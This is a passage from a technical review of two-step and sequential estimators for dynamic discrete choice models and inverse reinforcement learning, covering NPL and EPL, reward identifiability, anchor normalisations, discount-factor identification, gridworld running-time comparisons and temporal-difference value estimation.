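| 500 | 0.909 | 0.257 | 0.142 |
| 2,000 | 0.260 | 0.231 | 0.074 |
| 8,000 | 0.094 | 0.161 | 0.035 |

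Undamped iteration diverges, but with 500 observations the first-stage estimate is so poor that iterating still improves on it. With 8,000 observations, the first stage is good and undamped iteration makes the estimate worse. Damped iteration does better than both the first stage alone and undamped iteration at every sample size. However, it still diverges in Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's game. If damping gives the update weight α and the previous estimate the rest, each pass multiplies the gap between the two firms by 1 + α, so damping only slows the gap's growth.

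### Restoring fast convergence

Dearing and Blevins (2025), in *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, change the NPL update. NPL updates each firm's policy as though its rivals' policies were fixed. Their efficient pseudo-likelihood (EPL) method updates all firms' policies jointly and accounts for how the firms respond to one another.

Let Q now contain the choice-specific values of every firm, and let Φ(θ,Q) be the right-hand side of their soft Bellman equations, with the rivals' choice probabilities computed from Q. In equilibrium Q = Φ(θ,Q). Starting from θ_{k−1} and Q_{k−1}, EPL approximates the equilibrium values for a trial θ by

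Q_k(θ) = Q_{k−1} − [I − Φ_Q]⁻¹ [Q_{k−1} − Φ(θ,Q_{k−1})],

where Φ_Q contains the slopes of Φ with respect to Q at the previous estimates. The last bracket measures how far the old values are from equilibrium at the trial θ. Multiplying by the inverse matrix accounts for the whole chain of responses, in which one firm's change alters another's best response, which alters the first firm's again. The analyst then chooses the θ that makes the recorded choices most likely and starts the next pass.

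This is nearly a step of Newton's method, and it restores the zero-Jacobian property. Dearing and Blevins therefore prove that every pass gives an estimate as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples, provided the initial estimates are good enough. Further passes converge quickly to the maximum-likelihood estimate. When the reward is linear in its features, so is Q_k(θ), and each pass again involves solving linear systems and fitting a logit.

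In the two-firm game, we can apply the same kind of step directly to the policies. Starting from 33 and 34 per cent and θ = −1.98, one pass moves both firms to 33.5 per cent and leaves θ at −1.98. Later passes stay close to these values.

Dearing and Blevins compared NPL and EPL on a simulated game with five firms and 160 states, using 1,000 data sets per experiment. When the true competition parameter was 4, NPL never converged within 100 passes and its estimates clustered around 2.6. EPL always converged, and its estimates centred on 4. They also used a two-firm game with several equilibria. In one equilibrium where NPL is unstable, NPL's bias didn't shrink as the sample size grew from 250 to 1,000. EPL's bias was about a tenth of NPL's at 250 and a hundredth at 1,000. EPL had lower mean squared errors even in an equilibrium where NPL is stable.

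The joint update requires larger linear systems. In the five-firm game, NPL solves systems of 160 equations for each firm separately, whereas EPL solves systems of 1,600 for all five together. In the worst case, each EPL pass would take 200 times as long as an NPL pass, but most of the matrix entries are zero, and Dearing and Blevins found that it took four to eight times as long. EPL needs fewer passes, and its total time was longer than NPL's under weak competition but shorter under strong competition. Chen and colleagues also found EPL slower but more accurate in games, and stopping its linear solver early cut its run time by up to 58 per cent.

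### More than one equilibrium

NPL and EPL both need a reasonable starting point, which the first stage provides. The first stage also solves a problem that full inverse planning faces only in games. A single decision-maker's soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution, but a game can have several equilibria for the same θ. For example, two identical firms might share a market equally, or one might dominate it because both expect it to. To compute the likelihood of each trial θ, an analyst using full inverse planning would have to find every equilibrium, which may be impossible in practice, and pick the one that fits the record best.

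With a two-step estimator, the analyst doesn't have to solve for any of the equilibria. The observed choice frequencies show what each firm could expect of its rivals, and fitting the reward only requires that each firm's choices be optimal given those expectations. A single pass therefore gives consistent estimates even in Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's game, where repeated passes do not.

This assumes, as Dearing and Blevins do, that every market in the record is in the same equilibrium. If markets are in different equilibria, the pooled frequencies again describe a policy that no firm follows. Multiple equilibria also become a problem again when the analyst uses the fitted reward to predict the effects of a new tax, because the analyst has no frequencies yet from which to tell which equilibrium the firms will play.

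## Which rewards can choice data not tell apart?

Even for a single decision-maker, many different rewards imply the same choice probabilities, so an analyst who knew the probabilities π exactly still couldn't work out the reward r. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so π contains only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. A reward for every state and action has |S||A| numbers, so one number per state remains undetermined.

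The two-state machine has four rewards but only two replacement rates, so the earlier calculations had a single answer only because of two assumptions. These were that replacing a new machine costs the same as replacing an old one, and that the reward for keeping a new machine is zero.

### The family of equivalent rewards

Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s), the definition of Q gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

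The analyst can observe the first term but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any function of the state can take the place of V. Substituting a function v for V in the formula defines a reward r for which exp(r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)) equals π(a|s) exp v(s). Since the probabilities π(a|s) sum to one over actions, the log of the sum of these terms is v(s). So v is the solution of the soft Bellman equation for r, and the softmax rule returns π.

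Subtracting the formula for one reward from the formula for another shows that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they are related by

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)|s,a] − h(s)

for some function h. Under r̃ the person pays h(s) in the current state and receives the discounted value of h(s′) for the next one. Next period's payment cancels this period's receipt, and so on for ever, until all that remains is −h of the starting state, which no choice can affect. Machine-learning researchers call this reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that it leaves ordinary optimal policies unchanged too.

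Setting h equal to V gives r̃ = log π. This reward fits any record perfectly but doesn't explain the choices, because it just gives an action a low reward wherever the action is rare. Under this reward the value function is zero in every state, whatever the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so the person never has a reason to look ahead.

Full inverse planning has the same limit. Its likelihood depends on θ only through π_θ, so every reward in the family has the same likelihood, and solving the planning problem more accurately doesn't help distinguish them. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. They gave a numerical optimiser the exact policy and transition probabilities and ran it from six starting points. The rewards it found reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were far from the true one.

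### Fixing one action's reward

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor action, a₀, whose reward they assume they know in every state. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with the proof that this assumption is enough. Recovering the rewards takes three steps.

1. Solve V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′). This is a linear system with one unknown for each state, and it has exactly one solution.
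2. Compute Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every other action.
3. Subtract the future: r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

For the machine, suppose the analyst anchors replacement at zero. Replacement always leads to a new machine, so V(new) = 2.303 + 0.9 V(new), which gives 23.026. Then V(old) = 0.916 + 0.9 × 23.026 = 21.640. The rewards for keeping are

r(new,keep) = 23.026 − 0.105 − 0.9 × 21.640 = 3.445,

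r(old,keep) = 21.640 − 0.511 − 0.9 × 21.640 = 1.653.

The true rewards for keeping are 0 and −1.792, and the true reward for replacing is −3.445. All four recovered rewards are therefore 3.445 too high, which does not affect any choice. The anchor worked here because the true reward for replacing is the same in both states, as in Rust's bus model.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, generalise the anchor to a reference policy ν. In the simplest version the analyst assumes that ν earns zero on average in every state, so that Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s,a) = 0. The analyst first treats log π as if it were the reward and computes the value of following ν:

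q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) Σ_a′ ν(a′|s′) q(s′,a′).

The reward is then r(s,a) = q(s,a) − Σ_a′ ν(a′|s) q(s,a′). An anchor action with zero reward is the special case in which ν always picks the same action. The average reward under ν must be known, but it doesn't have to be zero. For example, if another data set records the payoffs of people who followed ν, the analyst can use their average payoff in each state. A later section explains how to estimate these quantities when the state space is large.

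### When the choice matters

A wrong anchor can produce wrong predictions, even though some reward that satisfies it will fit whatever behaviour is observed. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because such a reward always exists. Suppose a better lubricant gives a new machine that the owner keeps a 50 per cent chance of still being new next period, where before it always became old, and nothing else changes. The table shows four rewards that all imply the original replacement rates of 10 and 40 per cent, and the rates each implies with the lubricant.

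| Reward | Keep new | Keep old | Replace new | Replace old | Predicted rate, new | Predicted rate, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1.79 | −3.45 | −3.45 | 7% | 54% |
| log π | −0.11 | −0.51 | −2.30 | −0.92 | 10% | 40% |
| Anchor: keeping earns zero | 0 | 0 | −1.83 | −0.04 | 11% | 36% |
| Uniform random policy earns zero | 1.32 | 0.42 | −1.32 | −0.42 | 9% | 45% |

The owner should replace old machines more often, because a new one now stays new for longer. The log π reward predicts no change, as it would for any change in the transition probabilities. The reward with keeping as the anchor predicts that the owner will replace old machines less often. It describes an owner who doesn't mind old machines and finds them almost free to replace, so having a new machine for longer has no appeal. The original choice data are consistent with this reward.

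The anchor is therefore an assumption about the person and needs justification. A zero reward may be reasonable for a firm that stays out of a market, but it is harder to defend for a parent who stays at home, if the value of being at home depends on the children's ages. *Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Binary Choice Models* (Chou, Ridder and Shi, 2024) calls such normalisations arbitrary and cites three earlier papers on the bias they cause. The paper avoids an anchor by assuming that the reward is linear in the observed state variables. Linearity is also an assumption, though an analyst may find it easier to defend.

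### Which predictions survive

Some predictions, such as the effect of a known tax or subsidy, are the same for every reward in the family, so the analyst can make them without choosing an anchor. If two rewards differ only by shaping, they still do after the analyst adds the same subsidy to both. Under the true costs, the earlier subsidy of 1 unit for each replacement raised the rates to 19 and 59 per cent. Adding the subsidy to log π gives the same rates, even though log π does not explain the choices.

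Removing an action also has the same effect under rewards that choice data cannot tell apart, as van der Laan and colleagues show, because the remaining actions lead to the same states as before. Comparisons between policies are also the same under these rewards. Starting with a new machine and leaving out the taste shocks, the true reward gives a total of −16.13 for never replacing and −34.45 for always replacing. With log π, the totals are −4.70 and −23.03. Never replacing is better by 18.32 in both cases. The differences match only if the analyst evaluates both policies with the original transition probabilities and discount factor.

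A proportional change in a cost is different because its size depends on the cost's level. Halving the true replacement cost would raise replacement rates to 29 per cent for new machines and 71 per cent for old ones. Halving the replacement costs in the table's third row gives rates of 24 and 43 per cent.

In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) develop a general framework for deciding which predictions choice data can support, including predictions about such non-additive changes and about changes in the available actions. They apply it to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmers' use of land, and find in both cases that the data determine some useful predictions but not others.

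How much this helps depends on the questions people ask. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues say that only a narrow set of predictions has a single answer, and they study how to report a range of answers for the rest. In the machine example, an analyst unwilling to choose between the table's rewards would have to report that the lubricant could move the replacement rate for old machines to anywhere from 36 to 54 per cent. Including other rewards from the same family would widen the range.

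Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, argue that choice data don't determine the effects of a change in a game even when they would determine the effects of a similar change for a single decision-maker. Even a simple subsidy changes how a firm's rivals behave, so for that firm it acts partly like a change in the transition probabilities.

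### What a second environment adds

In the lubricant example, an analyst who can observe the same owner before and after the change can use the new replacement rates to rule out most of the family of rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors are usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the reward is the same in both.

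The formula for r must hold in each environment, with that environment's policy and values. Setting the two versions equal gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, the values in each state before and after the change. The equations determine the reward if the actions have sufficiently varied effects on the transitions. They do so for the machine, where four observed rates are more than enough to determine the three differences among its four rewards. Because there is one more rate than needed, the data can also contradict the model, in which case no reward fits both environments.

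In the ten-state experiment, the first policy came from a person with a discount factor of 0.95. Cao and colleagues then added the policy of a second person with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25. With both policies, the optimiser recovered the reward up to a constant from all six starting points, apart from small numerical errors. Real people with such different discount factors may well have different rewards too, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

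This experiment uses exact policies, so it also leaves out estimation error. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward if the environments are too similar. Suppose the lubricant gives a new machine only a 2 per cent chance of staying new. The predicted replacement rate for old machines is then 40.4 per cent under the true reward and 39.9 per cent under the reward with keeping as its anchor. The analyst would need nearly 40,000 observations of old machines before this difference was twice the standard error of the observed rate. If the chance is 50 per cent, about 30 are enough.

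A known end date can serve the same purpose as a second environment, because the same reward leads to different choices as less time remains. Cao and colleagues show that these differences can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths through the states.

Some machine-learning methods assume instead that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Differences in log π then reflect only differences in where the actions lead. For transitions without randomness, Cao and colleagues give a simple test of whether this assumption determines the reward up to a constant. Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same starting state, and the reward is determined if chains of links connect all the states. The machine passes this test, but its owner's behaviour contradicts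 the assumption. Each action leads to the same state whether the machine is new or old, so an owner who cared only about the state would replace new and old machines at the same rate.

### When can choices reveal the discount factor?

Recovering the reward with an anchor action works for any discount factor β between 0 and 1, and each β gives a different reward that fits the observed choices exactly. The choices alone therefore can't determine how much weight a person gives to future rewards. Many economists assume a value for β, such as 0.95.

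Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study a common way to get evidence on the discount factor β. The analyst looks for two states in which an action has the same immediate reward but different later consequences. If the person chooses differently in the two states, those later consequences must be the reason. In one example, from American prescription-drug insurance, patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of their drugs until their spending for the year reached 2,510 dollars, and then the full cost up to 5,726 dollars. Someone who ignores the future would cut back only after the price rises, while someone who looks ahead would start earlier. The comparison requires a prescription to have the same immediate benefit at two levels of spending below 2,510 dollars.

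Abbring and Daljord show that this assumption is weaker evidence about the discount factor β than economists had thought. A person's response to a future difference depends both on β, which measures how much they care about the future, and on how much is at stake there. The inferred stakes also depend on β, so a low β with large stakes can produce the same response as a high β with small ones. In an example with three states and two actions, β values of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the data exactly. In general, for any limit below 1, only finitely many values of β under that limit can fit the data.

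Renewal and terminating actions remove this ambiguity. Suppose Zurcher's monthly cost of keeping an engine were the same at two mileages, s₁ and s₂. Write L(s) for log π(keep|s) − log π(replace|s). Then

L(s₁) − L(s₂) = β Σ_s′ [p(s′|s₁,keep) − p(s′|s₂,keep)] [−log π(replace|s′)].

β is the only unknown here, so it equals a ratio of two observable numbers as long as the sum on the right isn't zero. If a problem has ρ-period finite dependence and both plans repeat one fixed action after the first choice, at most ρ values of β can fit. Abbring and Daljord doubt that the assumption suits the buses, since running costs probably rise with mileage at all mileage levels. But the data can sometimes show that the assumption is false, because there may be no β that satisfies the equation.

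Assuming a parametric form for the reward also generally allows the analyst to recover β along with the reward parameters, according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). This is why Rust could compare β = 0.9999 with β = 0. If he had allowed a separate operating cost for every mileage bin, both versions would have fitted the replacement frequencies perfectly. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that, even with a parametric reward, a range of discount factors can fit the same choices if the shocks aren't assumed to be Gumbel.

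## How well do two-step methods work for inverse reinforcement learning?

Full inverse planning and the two-step estimator narrow the reward to the same set of candidates, so the choice between them depends on computing time and how much data each needs. Economists have compared them on those grounds since the 1990s. Machine-learning researchers started much later, mostly using small simulated tasks where they could check the estimates against the true reward.

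### Rewards from classifiers

Klein, Geist and colleagues, who work in machine learning, developed a two-step method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012), which cites no economics. They treat copying an expert as a classification problem, in which the computer predicts the action from the state. Their classifier gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of explanatory variables, and predicts the action with the highest score. The explanatory variables for action a in state s are the discounted feature totals that the expert collects after taking a and then carrying on as usual. These play the same part as the x_k(s,a) in the two-step estimator, so the learned weights are the reward parameters θ and an action's score is its long-run value. The expert is assumed to have no taste shocks and always take the best action, so the classifier only has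 to score the recorded action above the others by some margin.

Klein and colleagues proved that the expert's behaviour is nearly optimal for the recovered reward if the classifier makes few mistakes and the feature totals are accurate. The guarantee is weak when future rewards carry a lot of weight. With exact totals, β = 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and a classifier that errs 1 per cent of the time, the bound on the expert's shortfall from the optimum is at least 1.8 units. For comparison, a reward of 1 in every period would be worth 10 units.

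A record of expert behaviour also lacks the totals for actions the expert didn't take. Klein and colleagues assumed that a wrong action only delays the expert by one step, so its totals are β times those of the right action. Klein's thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, compares the wrong action to a passenger briefly nudging the wheel of a driving-school car, and warns that the assumption is unsuitable where a small mistake can't be undone.

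The 2012 paper tests the method on a simulated three-lane motorway. The expert is rewarded for speed and penalized for collisions and leaving the road, and the reward has a separate parameter for each of 729 states. After about 100 recorded moves, the recovered reward led to driving almost as good as the expert's. The method matched an older algorithm that solved the planning problem 70 times using a perfect model of the simulator, and ran about 100 times faster. A classifier that copied actions did worse with 400 moves than the new method did with about ten.

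Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the order of the steps. They first train any classifier that scores actions and treat its scores q(s,a) as if they were Q(s,a). For each recorded move from s to s′, the ordinary Bellman equation then gives a reward of q(s,a) − β max q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Regressing these rewards on s and a averages out the randomness in the transitions and extends the reward to unrecorded moves. In the thesis, the cascaded method beat the earlier one on the standard mountain car task with only 10 recorded moves, and about equalled it from 30 moves onwards. On the motorway, the cascaded method was slightly but significantly better with 49 moves or more.

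The cascaded method can return any member of the family of equivalent rewards, because adding the same amount to every score in a state changes the reward but none of the classifier's predictions. For example, if a classifier scores the actions of the two-state machine's owner by log π, the formula gives a replacement cost of 2.21 for a new machine and 0.82 for an old one, although the true cost is 3.445 for both. The motorway and mountain-car tests couldn't detect such errors, because they used each reward in the environment it came from, where every member of the family leads to the same behaviour.

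### Choice probabilities in gridworlds

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017) takes the idea directly from Hotz and Miller. The algorithm counts choices to get π̂ and inverts the matrix I − βP̂ once. For each trial θ, it multiplies this inverse by the new rewards to get V, then applies the softmax rule to get a policy. It adjusts θ as maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning does, so the analyst still has to compute how often each trial policy would visit each state.

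Sharma and colleagues compared this with full inverse planning on simulated grids. In the first task, an agent must reach a target while avoiding obstacles, and wind pushes it to a random neighbouring square 30 per cent of the time. The second task, Objectworld, has coloured objects scattered over the grid. A square has a positive reward if it is close to objects of two particular colours, and a negative reward if it is close to only the first of them. Other colours don't affect the reward. Because the reward in Objectworld isn't linear in the distances to the objects, both methods used a small neural network to fit it.

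| Task | Grid | Full inverse planning (seconds) | Two-step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 32 × 32 | 584 | 271 |
| Reach a target | 64 × 64 | 1,813 | 552 |
| Reach a target | 128 × 128 | 15,062 | 3,119 |
| Objectworld, 2 colours | 16 × 16 | 1,623 | 296 |
| Objectworld, 2 colours | 32 × 32 | 9,116 | 1,580 |
| Objectworld, 8 colours | 32 × 32 | 19,446 | 4,799 |

The two-step method was two to six times as fast as full inverse planning. As the discount factor β rose, repeated substitution slowed down and the time for full inverse planning increased almost exponentially, while the time for the two-step method hardly changed.

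On some tasks the two-step method needed more data. In Objectworld, full inverse planning needed about 20 recorded trajectories to match the expert, and the two-step method needed about 40. In a third task, each block of neighbouring squares shared a reward, and most blocks had a reward of zero. Both methods did badly there with fewer than 20 trajectories and well with more than 60, but full inverse planning did better between those two amounts. In the target task, however, both methods approached the expert's performance with similar amounts of data.

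### One formula for four methods

Sanghvi and colleagues showed that Rust's algorithm, maximum causal entropy, the two-step estimator and NPL all maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices under a softmax policy. The methods differ only in how they value the future. Let π̃ be a reference policy, which says how the person will behave from the next period on. Then

Q_θ(s,a) = r_θ(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) Σ_a′ π̃(a′|s′) [Q_θ(s′,a′) − log π̃(a′|s′)],

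and the model's choice probabilities are the softmax of Q_θ.

| Method | Reference policy π̃ | Work for each new θ |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's algorithm, maximum causal entropy | The optimal policy for that θ | Solve the soft Bellman equation |
| Two-step estimator | The estimated policy π̂ | Multiply matrices |
| NPL | π̂ on the first pass, then the policy fitted on the previous pass | Multiply matrices, with a new policy valuation once per pass |

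In the last two rows, π̃ doesn't depend on θ. The analyst can therefore compute in advance how many discounted visits to each state follow each state and action, then multiply these visits by the rewards for any θ. This works for neural-network rewards as well as linear ones, unless there are too many states to store the results.

### Running times

Sanghvi and colleagues timed the methods on Objectworld and on mountain car. In mountain car, the state is the car's position and speed, which they divided into 100 × 100 cells. All methods ran on the same kind of processor and used the same stopping rule, ending the search once the slope of the likelihood was close enough to zero.

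| Task | States | Full inverse planning (seconds) | NPL (seconds) | Two-step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 10,000 | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Objectworld, 4 colours | 256 | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Objectworld, 2 colours | 1,024 | 639 | 31 | 14 |
| Objectworld, 4 colours | 1,024 | 472 | 30 | 11 |
| Objectworld, 4 colours | 4,096 | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

The two-step estimator was 22 times as fast as full inverse planning on mountain car and 103 times as fast on the largest Objectworld. These speed-ups are much larger than those of Sharma and colleagues, probably in part because the later version doesn't recompute the visits for every θ.

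Sanghvi and colleagues also timed each part of the calculation. The two-step estimator saved time by making each update of θ faster. On mountain car, one update took 115 seconds with full inverse planning and 1.8 seconds with the two-step estimator, which was about 60 times as fast. On the largest Objectworld, the times were 5.1 and 0.14 seconds, making the two-step estimator nearly 40 times as fast. Before its updates, the two-step estimator needed 38 seconds of preparation on mountain car and about 5 seconds on Objectworld.

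Dividing the total times by these figures gives a rough number of updates. On mountain car, full inverse planning made about 36 updates and the two-step estimator made about 85. On the largest Objectworld, full inverse planning made about 2,100 and the two-step estimator made about 700. Part of the hundredfold speed-up therefore came from full inverse planning needing three times as many updates to satisfy the stopping rule, which might not happen on another task.

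The mountain car comparison also shares a weakness with Su and Judd's test of constrained optimisation, because Sanghvi and colleagues solved the planning problem by repeated substitution alone. This took 106 of the 115 seconds per update. Policy iteration inverts a matrix in each round, and an inversion of the same size took 9 seconds. If four rounds were enough, full inverse planning would have taken roughly 1,700 seconds instead of 4,196, which is still about nine times as long as the two-step estimator took. On the largest Objectworld, repeated substitution took only 2.9 seconds per update and a matrix inversion took 2.1, so policy iteration would have saved no time.

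The times for NPL are higher than necessary because Sanghvi and colleagues always ran ten passes on mountain car and five on Objectworld, although they saw no change in the policy after the third. Ten passes still took only three times as long as one.

### How the ranking depends on the data

Sanghvi and colleagues compared the methods on several measures, including how much true reward an agent would lose by planning with the inferred reward. Given enough trajectories, all the methods recovered similar rewards and performed about equally well in every task. With few trajectories, their ranking depended on the features.

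Full inverse planning clearly outperformed the two-step estimator and NPL in Obstacleworld, a grid where each square is a path, an obstacle or the goal. The true reward is 0.2 for a path, 0 for an obstacle and 1 for the goal. The data contained between 1 and 50 trajectories. Full inverse planning did well even with few trajectories, while the other two methods needed many more to do as well.

Full inverse planning can work from a few trajectories because it adjusts θ only until the policy's expected feature totals match the recorded ones. In Obstacleworld, this means estimating the average time the expert spends on paths, on obstacles and at the goal, which doesn't take much data. An expert who walks around one obstacle provides evidence about all of them, including those in parts of the grid that nobody visited. The planning step then computes what the expert would do there.

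The two-step estimator needs the expert's choice probabilities in every state that affects future value. If no recorded trajectory crosses a square, the analyst has no choice frequencies for it and must assume some probabilities. Assuming random choices implies that the expert would wander at random after leaving the recorded route, which makes the estimated values of nearby actions wrong.

Another experiment shows that it matters which states are missing. Sanghvi and colleagues hid the expert's policy in part of Obstacleworld and replaced it with random choices. When they hid only the diagonal corridor that leads to the goal, NPL still recovered the reward, because the known choices on either side led the agent back towards the goal. When they hid everything below the corridor, NPL failed completely. Full inverse planning did well in both cases.

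NPL's failure contrasts with Aguirregabiria and Mira's simulations of bus managers, where NPL gave good estimates after two or three passes even when the first policy consisted of random numbers. Their records contained choices across the whole range of mileages, so the first fit had data with which to correct the random policy. Sanghvi and colleagues point out that NPL is only sure to reach the full-planning estimate if the first policy is close enough to the true one. Their version also weights each state by how often the estimated policy would visit it, so random choices in the hidden region distort the weights as well as the values.

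Sharma and colleagues had found no such gap in their own target task, even though its features were similar. One possible explanation is that their task, unlike Obstacleworld, had wind, which would have scattered their agents over more of the grid.

Full inverse planning had no advantage on mountain car. Sanghvi and colleagues gave each of the 10,000 states its own feature, so a visit to one state gave no information about the reward in another. With such features, estimating the feature totals takes as much data as estimating the policy, so the extra computation brings no benefit. All the methods did badly with 100 trajectories and about equally well from around 400.

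The evidence on neural-network rewards is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that the two-step method needed twice as many trajectories on Objectworld, but Sanghvi and colleagues later found no difference between the methods with anywhere from 1 to 200 trajectories. The two experiments used different grids and different numbers of colours. A network can in principle generalise across states, as the three Obstacleworld features do, but how well it does so depends on its size and on how the analyst describes the states.

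These are old results on small problems. The largest grid had 16,384 squares, and the simulated experts mostly followed either the softmax rule or an optimal policy with random errors added. The results still show that the two-step estimator can need much less computation without losing accuracy when the record covers the states that matter, and that it can fail badly when the record misses them.

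### Beyond small grids

More recent two-step methods replace counting and matrix inversion with general-purpose prediction software. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) estimates the policy with a classifier and the values with regressions, much as the cascaded method did. Unlike the cascaded method, this one requires the analyst to state a normalisation, such as an anchor action, which determines which reward in the family it returns. Its guarantee has separate terms for errors in the policy and errors in Q, so the analyst can tell which step to improve. In their experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier two-step method that uses neural networks and relies on an anchor action. This comparison doesn't show how the method would rank against full inverse planning.

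The largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is the Google Maps project, which Barnes and colleagues published in 2024. It approximated the planning problem instead of replacing it with choice frequencies. Rawat and Rust report that its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent worldwide. The fitted reward reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

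Road maps are well suited to planning. A driver who turns left ends up on a known road, so the planner doesn't have to average over possible next states, and each junction offers only a few turns. One sweep of value iteration therefore takes a few operations per road instead of |A||S|² in total. Most trips are also local. The roads of Madrid don't affect a trip across Toronto, so the computation can run separately for different regions.

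Estimating choice probabilities for the same problem would be difficult, because the best turn at a junction depends on the driver's destination, so the state has to include it. A network with a million junctions has a trillion pairs of junction and destination, and 110 million trips with 100 junctions each would cover about 1 per cent of them at most. A two-step analyst couldn't rely on counting recorded turns and would need a model to predict turns for the pairs with no recorded trips. Full inverse planning can fill those gaps from the map, provided that the reward for each road is the same whatever the destination. Google needed planning software anyway, because it recommends routes by planning with the fitted reward.

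## How can the values be estimated without a model of the environment?

The two-step estimator removes the planning, but it still needs the transition probabilities p. Google could plan routes because a road map shows where each turn leads. Most records of behaviour don't include the equivalent information, so p has to be estimated, which is hard when the state has several continuous variables.

Suppose an analyst has records of 3,000 firms deciding whether to enter a market, with one transition for each firm. The state consists of five continuous variables, such as productivity, and whether the firm was in the market last year. Splitting each continuous variable at its median gives 64 states. With two actions, the analyst has to estimate 128 distributions of next year's state, from an average of about 23 transitions each. This grid puts very different firms in the same state, but a finer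 one would leave too few transitions to estimate each distribution.

Economists often assume that each variable follows an autoregression, in which next year's value is a constant plus a fixed fraction of this year's value plus noise. This model has few parameters, but if it is wrong, it introduces error into the inferred reward. The analyst also has to average future values over every state that might come next, which is slow with five variables.

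*Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Adusumilli and Eckardt, 2025) avoids estimating p by using temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that Richard Sutton formulated in 1988.

### Learning from the next step

The two-step estimator needs p only to compute the explanatory variables of its logit. These are x(s,a) and e(s,a), the discounted totals of a feature f and of later taste shocks, which satisfy

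x(s,a) = f(s,a) + β E[x(s′,a′)],

e(s,a) = β E[−log π(a′|s′) + e(s′,a′)],

where s′ and a′ are next period's state and action, and E averages over everything that can follow s and a. The usual method computes this average from p̂ and π̂. But the record already contains draws from the right distribution, because whenever somebody took a in s, it shows which s′ and a′ came next.

Temporal-difference learning uses these draws one at a time. It starts from any guess for x and changes it after each recorded transition:

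x(s,a) ← x(s,a) + α[f(s,a) + βx(s′,a′) − x(s,a)].

Here α is a small step size. The term in brackets, the temporal-difference error, is the difference between the current estimate and a target made from this period's feature and the estimate for the next step.

For the two-state machine with β = 0.9, the correct discounted number of replacements is 3.622 after replacing and 2.835 after keeping. If the owner keeps the machine, it is old next period. If he then replaces it, the target is 0.9 × 3.622 = 3.260, and if he keeps it again, the target is 0.9 × 2.835 = 2.552. He replaces old machines 40 per cent of the time, so the average target is 0.4 × 3.260 + 0.6 × 2.552 = 2.835, which is the correct total for keeping. Once the estimates are correct, the errors in individual targets therefore cancel on average and the estimates stop drifting. Rawat and Rust describe the procedure as a random approximation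 to solving the linear system of policy valuation. With a table of values, it converges if every state and action keeps occurring and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/t.

Choosing x to minimise the squared temporal-difference errors gives a biased answer, as Kang shows for the soft Bellman equation. The squared error includes the variance of the next step's value, so minimising it favours values that vary too little. In the machine example, the correct totals leave errors of 0.425 and −0.283, whose squares average 0.12. Totals that differed less between the two actions could reduce this average but would be wrong. Temporal-difference learning avoids the problem by treating the target as a fixed number while it adjusts x(s,a).

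### Two ways to fit the values

A table can't hold a separate total for every value of a continuous state. Adusumilli and Eckardt therefore approximate x(s,a) by a weighted sum φ(s,a)ᵀω of k chosen functions, such as the state variables and their products with the action. Repeated updates settle where the temporal-difference errors are uncorrelated with all k functions, and the analyst can solve for that point directly:

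ω = [average of φ(s,a)(φ(s,a) − βφ(s′,a′))ᵀ]⁻¹ × [average of φ(s,a)f(s,a)].

The averages run over the recorded transitions. The analyst estimates e(s,a) by replacing f(s,a) with −β log π̂(a′|s′), where the choice probabilities π̂ come from a first stage such as a flexible logit. The same logit regression as before then gives the reward parameters θ. In the firm-entry problem, k is 16 or 17, so the linear systems are tiny regardless of the number of states. If the number of states is finite and φ has one function for each state-action pair, the estimates match those of the two-step estimator with counted frequencies exactly.

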